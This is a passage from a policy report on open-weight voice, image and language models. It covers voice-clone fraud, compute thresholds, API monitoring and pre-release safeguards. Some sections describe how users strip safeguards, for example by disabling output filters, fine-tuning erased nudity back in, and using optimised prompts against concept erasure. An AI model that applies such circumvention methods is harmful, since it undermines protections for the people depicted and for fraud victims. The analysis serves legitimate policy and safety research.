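Some safeguards survive when a cooperative developer fine-tunes a model. The Bangla speech model in *BanglaBox* (2026) inherited a watermark from its base model, and its developers kept it on for all output. Other releases leave safeguards to the user. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a downloadable cloning model and urges practitioners to consider watermarks and consent checks before building products on it. Fraudsters running such models at home have no reason to follow that advice or to keep a watermark on.

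Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice-TTS, a voice model that can generate 90 minutes of conversation between four speakers, soon after releasing it. The company published the model on 25 August 2025 and had removed the code by 4 September. *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's page on the code-sharing site GitHub, gives only one reason, in a statement dated 5 September: people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent".

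By then a user had already posted a backup. The licence allowed copying, and the backup's maintainers later added software for fine-tuning the model on new voices. Others reposted the weights of a larger version. Although Microsoft had withdrawn the official software, its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face still offered the weights of the smaller 1.5B version in 2026 and showed about 35,000 recent downloads.

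Microsoft's next speech model, VibeVoice-Realtime, released in December 2025, offers only voices that Microsoft prepared in advance. The company says in *VibeVoice* (2025) that this restriction is partly meant to reduce the risk of deepfakes. The same Hugging Face page showed 649,000 downloads for the new model, about 18 times as many as for the older one. These figures leave out unofficial copies, and the new model may also be more popular because it is smaller and faster. Still, the difference suggests that many users want a good synthetic voice and don't need to copy anyone's.

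### What listeners can hear

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested whether voice clones sound like the right person and whether they sound human. They cloned the voices of 220 speakers with the commercial service ElevenLabs and recruited 604 listeners. One group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether both clips were of the same person. The median listener answered "same" for 83% of pairs containing a real voice and its clone, 100% of pairs of real clips from one person, and 11% of pairs from two people with similar voices.

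Tang and Groh's larger test produced lower numbers. They collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures, using another commercial cloning system. Listeners answered "same" 59% of the time for a clone and a real recording of its speaker, 69% for two real recordings of one speaker, and 26% for two different speakers. Clones did worse here partly because the whole task was harder: the real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and people sound different from one occasion to the next. The two studies agree better if each clone result is placed between the results for different speakers (0%) and for the same speaker (100%):

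- Barrington and colleagues: (83.3 − 11.1) ÷ (100 − 11.1) = 81%
- Tang and Groh: (59 − 26) ÷ (69 − 26) = 77%

In both studies, the clones came about four-fifths of the way to passing as the speaker, though the comparison is rough because one study gives medians and the other gives averages.

Listeners also struggle to tell whether a voice is human. The other 300 people in the study by Barrington and colleagues identified 61% of clones as AI-generated but also mistook a third of the real voices for AI. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 real voices and their clones to 50 people, who labelled 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human. A repeat with 50 people gave figures of 70% and 72%. The conditions favoured the clones, since each was made from about four minutes of clean speech and the researchers removed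 audible faults.

Few of these tests use models that people can run at home. One exception is *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-SoVITS to clone three Mandarin speakers and tested how well 30 listeners could tell the clones from real voices. Accuracy was measured with an index called d′, where 0 means guessing. Listeners scored 0.27 on the fine-tuned clones, equivalent to being right about 55% of the time. After 12 minutes of listening to labelled examples, they scored 0.34, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. However, the training made them more likely to label any voice as AI, including real ones. Public campaigns that teach people to listen for faults could easily have the same effect.

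Most of these listeners didn't know the speakers, whereas a parent knows a child's voice well. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that people match familiar voices more accurately, so the tests may overstate how easily a clone fools a relative in calm conditions. Accent can matter too, as listeners in *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) rated clones of accented speakers as less like the originals. But none of the tests reproduces a phone call in which a frightened parent hears a few seconds of crying.

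### Fraud cases and the tools behind them

In May 2026 a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in California and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like the daughter sobbing, then kept Del Mastro on the phone for five hours while she wired $5,400 to Mexico. Her daughter was at work the whole time, as Arshad (2026) reports in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. Foran's *‘It sounded like my brother’* (2026) describes an Ontario woman who lost more than C$12,000 to a caller she took for her brother. Foran's *Ontario man loses $6,000 after falling victim to an emergency scam* (2026) describes a man who lost C$6,000 to a caller who sounded exactly like his son.

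The public accounts of these calls don't establish whether the fraudsters used an open model or a company's service, and they don't firmly establish that any voice was cloned. Callers pretended to be relatives in trouble long before voice cloning existed, and a stranger's sobs can be convincing on a bad line.

Frauds against companies can cost far more. In 2024 a finance worker in Hong Kong at the engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The worker had suspected the original message, but the familiar faces and voices on the call were convincing. Impostors have also targeted governments. In mid-2025 someone posing as the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, using text and AI-generated voice messages on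 the app Signal. The tools used in these two cases are not publicly known.

In a well-known case of voice cloning from January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a robocall before the state's presidential primary, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. Barrington and colleagues report that the political consultant Steven Kramer paid Paul Carpenter, a magician, $150 for the recording. Carpenter made it with ElevenLabs, a closed service that offered cloning from $5 a month.

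One case can't show that fraudsters prefer closed services, especially since investigators are more likely to trace a clone made on a service, which keeps accounts and payment records, than one made at home. But fraudsters have had little need for an open model. In March 2025 the campaign group Consumer Reports tested six cloning products, and four, including ElevenLabs, let its researchers copy a voice from public audio once they ticked a box saying they had the right to. Stricter checks at those companies would stop casual users but push determined ones towards downloading open models.

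### Loss figures

The FBI began counting AI-related fraud separately in its figures for 2025. People filed 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the $20.9 billion in total reported losses. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, $632 million of the AI-related losses came from investment fraud, $30 million from fraud through business email accounts, and just over $5 million from calls from supposed relatives in distress, the category closest to voice cloning.

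None of these figures covers cloned voices alone. The investment category includes fake celebrity videos and text from chatbots, and the business category includes written messages as well as calls. The FBI applies the AI label only when the person complaining mentions AI, so it misses victims who never realised that AI was used. It can also include cases where a victim mistook a human impersonator for AI.

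A survey by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance, which Arshad cites, gives much higher totals for 2025, with 15 million American adults scammed and $68 billion lost. Respondents linked 12% of the scams to AI or a deepfake, compared with 2% of complaints to the FBI. Gallup doesn't count voice cloning separately either.

In the FBI's figures, people aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints and lost $352 million, an average of about $112,000 each, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. A bank that can question only some transfers would therefore do well to start with large ones from older customers.

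### Controls on calls

In February 2024 the US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), ruled that an AI-generated voice counts as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls. Callers generally need the recipient's consent to use such a voice, and recipients can sue callers who don't get it. The ruling works best against mass calls from a campaign or company that regulators can find. It adds little against a caller abroad who fakes a kidnapping, which is already a serious crime, and it doesn't cover messages on apps such as Signal.

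Even the Biden robocall case shows the limits of controls on voice-cloned calls. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from, which would have been a violation whatever voice he used. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state's criminal charges in 2025.

Caller authentication makes it harder to fake the number of a bank or a relative. Under the American system, STIR/SHAKEN, the phone company where a call starts attaches a digital signature stating how sure it is that the caller may use the number. The company receiving the call checks the signature and can block the call or warn the customer. The system depends on the first company checking callers carefully. Lingo Telecom gave the Biden calls the highest rating without proper checks and paid $1 million to settle the case.

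The system has gaps when calls cross older networks or come from countries that don't use it. More importantly, it verifies the number, not the speaker. Del Mastro didn't know the number that called her, but she believed the call because of the voice.

### Controls on payments and the end of voice passwords

Calling back on a number on file works however good the clone is, because the call reaches the real person. If the Arup worker had phoned the chief financial officer before paying, the fraud would probably have failed. Companies can require callbacks for large transfers and changes of bank details. For families, Kimberly Hyun, who studies voice and persuasion at the University of Cincinnati, recommends agreeing on a code word, which is a weaker check. Both checks depend on someone remembering to use them under pressure, which is why the caller who faked the kidnapping kept Del Mastro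 talking.

A bank can delay a payment even if the victim doesn't think to question the call. Since October 2024, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than before if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. In the United States, an FBI team asks banks to freeze transfers after a victim reports them. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The FBI received more than a million complaints that year, so few victims benefited. Delays and freezes also don't cover cash or most cryptocurrency, and a bank may release a payment if the fraudster has coached the customer to give an innocent explanation.

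To defeat a voice password, a clone has to fool a machine rather than a person. Some banks identify customers on the phone by comparing an embedding of their voice with a stored one. In 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone made with ElevenLabs to get into his own Lloyds Bank account this way. Developers of cloning models measure their progress by using speaker-recognition networks to score how similar a clone is to the original voice, so as cloning improves, clones also tend to get better at defeating these checks.

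Tang and Groh expect a typical bank system to accept even clones that human listeners would reject. They suggest adding a model trained on human judgments, but the best existing model they tested explained only 61% of the explainable variation in listeners' answers. Automatic detection of clones also remains largely unsolved, according to *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios*.

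A bank is therefore safer if it doesn't accept a voice as proof of identity and instead asks for something the caller must possess, such as a registered phone or a security key. This blocks the method Cox used. It doesn't protect a customer who passes every check and willingly sends the money to a fraudster, as Del Mastro and the Arup worker did.

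## Checking whether compute thresholds, developer rules and API monitoring apply

A bank can delay a suspicious transfer without knowing which model the caller used, but most laws and policies written for AI focus on the model or its developer. Some duties apply once training exceeds a certain amount of computation, and others apply to developers above a certain size. Companies also monitor customers who use their models through an API, a connection that sends each request to the company's server. Policymakers and companies developed these controls mainly for large models that stay on company servers.

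### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold triggers a legal duty when a model's training uses more than a stated number of FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Regulators favour training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains two compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard against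 theft. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version released in August 2022, makes a good test case because its developers published their training hours. Their model card, which the hosting company Replicate reproduces, gives 150,000 hours on A100s, a type of NVIDIA data-centre chip. An A100 can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second at 16 bits. If the chips averaged 30% of that:

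150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

That is 200 times below the EU's upper line and 2,000 times below California's.

The 30% utilization figure is the least certain input, but no plausible correction brings the model near the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and information on how busy these were isn't in the model card. At 10% utilization the total would be 1.7 × 10²² FLOP. At 100%, which is unattainable, it would be 1.7 × 10²³, or one fifty-ninth of the threshold. The hours are a total for the whole version 1 series, so they may slightly overstate the compute for version 1.4.

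Stable Diffusion comes closer to the lower threshold of 10²³, which it would have passed if the chips had averaged about 60% of their peak. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, shows that the Commission's draft set this threshold at 10²². On the 30% estimate, the model exceeds the draft threshold but not the final one.

Adapters are much further away. An RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, has a rated peak of about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the kind of arithmetic that training normally uses. A 15-minute run therefore takes at most:

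900 seconds × 1.65 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The card would need to run at full speed for about 1,900 years to reach 10²⁵ operations. Even if each of the almost 35,000 models of real people in the Oxford count had taken one fine-tuning run on the card, together they would have used a tenth of the computation used to train Stable Diffusion.

According to the Commission, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. For Stable Diffusion, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, over 100,000 times the compute used in the adapter run. Someone who exceeded it would have to document only the changes.

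Newer generators have probably exceeded the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission describes that amount of compute as typical for training a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset, and even the small FLUX 3 Image Klein has 5.6 billion parameters. But the duties that apply above this threshold concern documentation, copyright and training data, and none requires a developer to stop a model from producing intimate images of real people. Providers of models whose licence qualifies as free and open-source can skip most of the documentation, but they must still publish a summary of the training data, which could at least reveal the use of a collection like LAION-5B, which contained CSAM. A developer whose licence excludes the EU, as MiniMax's does for H3-Image, may argue that it never placed the model on the EU market.

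Even much larger open-weight models can stay below the upper threshold. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that several leading open-weight language models of 2025 and early 2026 were trained with between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training run or legal line | FLOP |
|---|---|
| 15-minute adapter run on an RTX 4090, at most | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| EU line for a modified version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.7 × 10²² |
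| Stable Diffusion 1.4, at 30% of peak speed | 5 × 10²² |
| EU line for general-purpose models | 10²³ |
| Several leading open-weight language models | 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ |
| EU line for systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| California's line | 10²⁶ |

Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly reply that the thresholds are meant to pick out the few models that might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy posted by PPC Land (2025), describe systemic risks as "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". On that view, a threshold that excludes Stable Diffusion is working as intended, and a legislator who wants to stop intimate-image abuse needs a different law. The EU's ban on nudification tools, for instance, has no compute threshold.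 It is among the additions to the AI Act that took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The reply is right about the purpose of the thresholds, though the Act allows a narrow exception. The European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights as systemic, and it can designate a model below the 10²⁵ threshold as posing systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Someone could argue that a widely downloaded image generator has that much impact, but the comparison with "the most advanced" models makes this argument difficult to win.

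Most of the pressure to revise the upper line has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher line to spare local companies. By April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months, and the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Raising the line would make sense for frontier models but would leave home generators even further below it.

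Lowering the compute threshold enough to cover adapters would also cover almost all other model training. A threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP would apply to anyone who trained any model on an RTX 4090 at full speed for ten minutes. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) estimates that training a standard system for recommending advertisements takes 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

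### Licensing and revenue tests

Licensing would require developers to get official permission before developing or releasing certain models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Congress has not enacted either proposal.

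A licensing law could cover image generators if it were based on abilities, such as making photorealistic pictures of people, instead of an amount of computation. It might work for the fairly small number of companies that train base models. But many of them are outside the United States, so an American law would have to cover foreign models offered to Americans, and people could still get the files from elsewhere. Licensing everyone who can make an adapter at home in 15 minutes isn't realistic.

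Some laws use revenue to exempt smaller developers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, puts its main duties on developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This spares start-ups and universities the cost of compliance, and it is reasonable if only rich companies can train the models that worry legislators. But a revenue test works poorly for voice cloning, because a volunteer project such as GPT-SoVITS can release a capable model. Some models from large companies also fall outside the Act's main duties. Microsoft and Alibaba earn far more than $500 million, but Microsoft's VibeVoice and Alibaba's Wan were almost certainly trained with too little computation to count as frontier models.

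Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate the general-purpose models that the law covers, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An order restricting access could close a company's service or its official download page, but it would not affect copies already on people's computers.

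Industry leaders have also concentrated on the most advanced models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Neither proposal covers small models that are already public.

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that no common standard governs the release of weights, so the decision rests on the developer's judgment. Their main example is gpt-oss, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. In July 2025 the company delayed the release for more safety tests. It fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks, concluded that the result was no more dangerous than existing models, and then released gpt-oss. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within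 weeks without presenting comparable tests. Users have since posted hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed.

OpenAI's reasoning compares a new model with those already available, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer of image generators could use it today to defend almost any release, because models that can produce intimate images have been public since 2022.

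The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank where the three work, proposes a standard in *Beyond the binary* for releasing models in tiers, with openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. It deliberately separates advanced general-purpose models from the much larger number of other open-weight models. If the tiers depended on general capability, an image generator would probably end up in the most permissive one. To prevent this abuse, a release standard would have to test specifically for intimate images of real people and for CSAM, which raises legal problems for the testers.

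### Use terms attached to open weights

A developer that can't monitor how people use its model can still restrict that use through a licence. Early versions of Stable Diffusion came with the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, according to their page on Hugging Face. The licence forbids using the model to exploit or harm minors or to harass people, among other things. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must attach the same restrictions.

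Kamachee and colleagues conclude that such terms are effectively unenforceable. To enforce them, the developer would first have to learn of the breach, but it cannot observe what people do with the model on their own computers. It would then have to identify the user, who may have downloaded the file anonymously or received it from a friend without the licence. The OpenRAIL-M licence reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but the developer has no connection to a file on a home computer through which it could do so.

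The developer's legal claim under the licence is also uncertain. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, because a training program produces them. If it doesn't, the licence terms may bind only people who agreed to them. The person in the picture usually can't sue under the licence, because it is an agreement between the developer and the user. The developer could sue, but it would spend money pursuing an individual who probably can't pay much in damages. Making CSAM is already a serious crime in many countries, and a licence is unlikely to deter people who are willing to risk prison.

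Many developers impose few or no conditions on use. Most of the leading open-weight language models in Epoch AI's table carry the label "unrestricted". Use terms are still worth having because, besides their effect on businesses, they can give a hosting site grounds to remove a modified model without first deciding whether the model is illegal.

### What API monitoring can see

When a model runs on the developer's server, the developer can check requests both before and after the model processes them. Software can first search the prompt for forbidden words and compare any uploaded photograph with a database of known abuse images. A classifier, a program trained to sort pictures into categories, can then check the result before the customer sees it. The developer can also look for patterns across requests. A single request to change a clothed woman's outfit in a photograph may be innocent,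 but 200 such requests from one account, each with a different woman, suggest a nudification business.

The developer loses nearly all of this when someone downloads the weights.

| On the company's server | On the user's computer |
|---|---|
| The company can read the prompt and see any source photograph | Neither leaves the computer |
| The company can refuse the request or withhold the result | A filter runs only if the user leaves it on |
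| The company can connect many requests to one account | There is no account |
| The company can suspend the customer | The user keeps a working copy |
| The company can correct a weakness for everybody | Only people who install the corrected version get it |
| The company can keep records for the police | The main evidence is on the user's own devices |

Suspension is the best-documented of these measures outside image generation. Puri cites a 2024 case in which OpenAI closed several accounts that had used its models for cyberattacks, and expects such closures to make offline models more attractive to attackers. That is plausible, but an attacker who moves offline has to set up the software and may have to settle for a weaker model. Monitoring can therefore still deter casual users, even when determined users can switch to offline models.

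Websites that run open-weight models could monitor requests in the same way, and a law could require their operators to do so. Because millions of people visit nudification sites, such a law might protect more victims than any rule about downloads. But a nudification site makes its money from the requests that screening would block. Even a mainstream company has to choose to use its powers, as the Grok case showed.

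Monitoring also reduces privacy, because a company that screens for abuse has to inspect everyone's prompts and family photographs, including those of the large majority who do nothing wrong. Some people run models at home to avoid this, and monitoring them the same way would require software that inspects what they do on their own computers.

### Language models on gaming cards

Image and voice generators became small enough to run at home early, and language models are following. This matters because a fraudster can combine a language model with a cloned voice to hold a conversation. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single RTX 5090, then priced under $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier.

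The estimate compares the scores of models that fit on the card with the earlier scores of leading models. According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, the lag was seven months on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 12 months on LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for specific benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LMArena fits that warning, because LMArena has no fixed list of correct answers to train on.

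Epoch's 2026 updates cover open-weight models of any size. In May, Epoch found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. In October, it put the gap in cyberattack skills at six to seven months. Most of those models are much too big for a gaming card. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one of the models in Epoch's table, needs about 118 GB for its weights even at 4 bits. The publications listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* by late November 2026 included no newer estimate for gaming cards than the figure of 6 to 12 months, which is over a year old.

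The lag for language models is also a poor guide to video. MiniMax's open-weight H3 led one of the video rankings in August 2026, so an abuser who wants the best available video editor may not have to wait.

These figures weaken the defenders' reply about thresholds. GPT-4's training compute exceeded the EU's upper threshold. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond in June 2023, while gpt-oss-20B, which fits on an ordinary gaming card, scored 62% in August 2025. GPT-4 wasn't a catastrophic danger, so a home model outscoring it isn't an emergency in itself. But if a more dangerous ability first appears in a model above the threshold, regulators may have only a year or two before a model with that ability can run at home.

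### Simulated campaigns on small models

Puri's January 2026 paper tries to measure how much harm small models could already do. It first uses scores for more than 5,000 open language models from a public leaderboard. Puri took the models that reached each performance level and found the size that a quarter of them fell below. For an average score of 35% across six benchmarks, that size had dropped about tenfold in a year.

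Puri then simulated four campaigns, taking their scale from real cases, and limited the attacker to models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

| Campaign | Case it follows | What the simulated attacker generates |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | A 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 texts and two images in 15 to 30 days |
| Political bots | A network of 13,000 Twitter accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
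| Fake nude images | A nudification app released in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
| Voice fraud | Scams that use a cloned voice | A spoken reply within one to two seconds |

Puri measured the arithmetic and memory traffic of each task, such as making one image or a few words of speech, on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. A simulation then added up the tasks in each campaign many times with different settings, and Puri widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions. A large part of each range was within the capacity of one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip. Ten V100s, which Puri says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, had more capacity than the highest estimate for any campaign.

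The V100 is not a gaming card, but the conclusion also holds for gaming cards. By NVIDIA's ratings, an RTX 4090 does 32-bit arithmetic about five times as fast as a V100 and moves data slightly faster. As a separate check on the image campaign, Klein's published speed implies that an RTX 5090, at four seconds per picture, would make 100,000 pictures in under five days. The mid-range RTX 4070 would need less than 11 days. Both times are well below the simulation's 50 to 100 days, and below the one month that Puri gives elsewhere in the paper.

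The image campaign must need far more computation than a day of transcription at a 20-seat call centre, although Puri reports that this and four other lawful uses of AI each need more than any of the four campaigns. Puri concludes that lower thresholds would affect legitimate users first. The estimate for the transcription is at most 10¹⁴ FLOP, which would allow about 1.3 billion operations for each of the campaign's 75,000 pictures. Stable Diffusion XL, the image model in the simulation, has about twice that many weights in its main network and uses them at every step. The argument against low thresholds still holds for adapters, which take less computation to train than the advertising system.

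Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models this small are good enough to carry out the campaigns. This doubt is serious for the emails and political posts, though Puri cites an experiment in which an open model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on politics than a human control group. It matters much less for images, because people already use small models to make CSAM and fake nudes.

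Puri argues that a campaign can do damage even if limits on computation keep it small, and gives the Brexit network's roughly 65,000 posts as an example. Intimate imagery is a stronger example, since a single picture sent round a school can harm the person in it.

Fraud requires more than computation. In the email simulation, Puri assumes that the attacker already controls the company email accounts that send the messages. A real attacker would have to break into those accounts and then find a bank that would accept the stolen money, and a faster graphics card wouldn't help them find one.

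## Building safeguards into a model before its weights are released

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer controls what the model learns and who can use it. Afterwards, the developer cannot change the copies that people have downloaded. Any safeguard therefore has to be in place before release and keep working even if users alter the model.

### Output filters

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with an output filter, a separate classifier that checked each finished picture for sexual content. Anyone who removed this check got the same pictures unfiltered, and a more accurate classifier would have had the same weakness.

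Filters still spare people from coming across sexual pictures by accident, and a company that builds an app on an open-weight model can run the filter on its own server, where customers can't reach it. But filters do almost nothing to stop a home user who wants such pictures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out of its list of safeguards specific to open-weight models because users can disable them so easily. The list begins with the training data.

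### Filtering the training data

A developer can try to keep a model from learning to draw sexual images by removing such images from the training data. A classifier scores every picture for sexual content, and the developer discards those above a chosen score. A strict cut-off also removes medical photographs and classical nudes, while a loose one leaves sexual pictures in.

The best-known failure of data filtering involved LAION-5B, a list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. The German non-profit LAION introduced it in March 2022, and it supplied the training images for the first Stable Diffusion models. In December 2023, David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported that it contained CSAM. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024. The cleanup did not change models already trained on the original list, and Kamachee and colleagues note that people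 still commonly use those models.

Removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from the training data is necessary, but it doesn't prevent a model from producing CSAM. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes the risk that a model that has learned what children and adult sexual content look like may be able to combine the two. A cautious developer would therefore exclude either all sexual content or all depictions of children from the training data.

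*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) tested removing images of children from training data. Because the real test would be illegal, the researchers used a harmless substitute, pictures of children wearing glasses. To simulate perfect filtering, they also chose a cartoon character, Sprigatito, that their model could not draw. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of Sprigatito, it could draw the character in glasses. They concluded that filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models" against someone willing to fine-tune.

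Kamachee and colleagues agree that a determined person can always teach a filtered model to make sexual images with enough fine-tuning, but argue that the extra work still deters many people. Research on language models gives some support for this. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described a model whose developers had removed text about biological hazards from its training data. It resisted hostile fine-tuning about ten times better than models protected after training.

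Filtering training data may not give lasting protection against generating nudity. Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and that it fails to build lasting protection against simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. A model needs a great deal of text to relearn virology, but one that already draws skin, bodies and poses has much less to relearn before it can produce nudity.

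### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Wan 2.1

Stability AI's release of Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022 provided a natural test. The company had trained this version on part of LAION-5B after removing adult content with LAION's filter. Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual images and models based on each version. The third row of the table is calculated from their other figures.

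| On Civitai | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 1 ÷ version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images found with three sexual search terms | 179,345 or more | 128 | 1,401 or more |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 199 |
| Other models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 81 |
| Sexual models per other model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

Version 2 was unpopular for every purpose, so the first row is weaker evidence for filtering than it looks. Version 1 had about 81 times as many non-sexual models, which accounts for most of the 199-fold gap in sexual ones. The ratios in the last row are fairer because they allow for popularity. By that measure, sexual models were about two and a half times as common for version 1, relative to other models. The first row can't be corrected in the same way because there is no count of non-sexual images. If images followed the same pattern as models, the 1,401-fold gap would shrink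 to about 17-fold.

The ratios could also understate the effect, because the filter may be one reason version 2 was unpopular. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't generate sexual content. Another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, so the filter was probably not the only reason. The true effect on sexual models is likely larger than 2.5-fold and well below 199-fold. That effect covers sexual content of every kind, most of which may have involved no real person. Users who rejected version 2 could also stay with version 1.

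Alibaba states in one sentence of its technical report on the video model Wan 2.1 that it scored all the training data for sexual content and filtered it accordingly. Wan still became the leading open-weight model family for sexual video. Kamachee and colleagues asked Alibaba for details of the filtering and received no reply.

Alibaba may have set a loose cut-off, or the filter may have worked and users trained the ability back in. Civitai hosts thousands of adapters that make video models better at sexual content. Retraining by users would also fit what happened with Stable Diffusion 2.0. Hobbyists didn't much like that model and had little reason to repair it when version 1 was available, whereas Wan was among the best open video models of its time and worth the effort. If users did retrain Wan, filtering is much more effective for a mediocre model than for an excellent one, and the Stable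 Diffusion comparison is a poor guide to what filtering would achieve for a leading model today.

Newer models that edit photographs also limit what filtering can achieve. The user supplies the picture of a private person, so the developer cannot filter out that person's likeness beforehand and can only try to weaken the model's ability to produce sexual content.

### Removing a concept after training

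Retraining a large model on cleaner data is expensive, so many developers and researchers try to remove a concept from a finished model instead. This is usually called concept erasure or unlearning. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) calls it the primary technique for making open-weight image models safer.

One common method reverses the formula that strengthens a prompt by exaggerating the difference between the noise estimates with and without it. The developer keeps an untouched copy of the model and trains a second copy towards the opposite target:

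target = original estimate without concept − λ × (original estimate with concept − original estimate without concept)

loss = (new estimate with concept − target)²

Suppose the original model estimates one number in the picture as 0.2 without the word "nude" and 0.5 with it. If λ is 1, the target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. Training repeats this across many noisy pictures until the word pushes the result away from nudity.

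The loss depends only on the model's final estimate, and this is why most removals are easy to reverse. Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, explain the problem with a rule from information theory:

information about the concept in the inner layers ≥ information about the concept in the output

A model altered to stop generating nudity may still represent it in detail in its inner layers. Fine-tuning then only has to reconnect these representations to the output, which takes far less training than learning the concept from scratch.

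Even fine-tuning with no bad intent can do this. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model on four pictures of a dog for 200 steps (rounds of adjusting the weights). The table gives the share of prompts that still produced nudity, according to an automatic detector. Software adjusted the "optimised" prompts to get round the removal.

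| Method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 52% | 83% | 94% | 95% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 92% | 94% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
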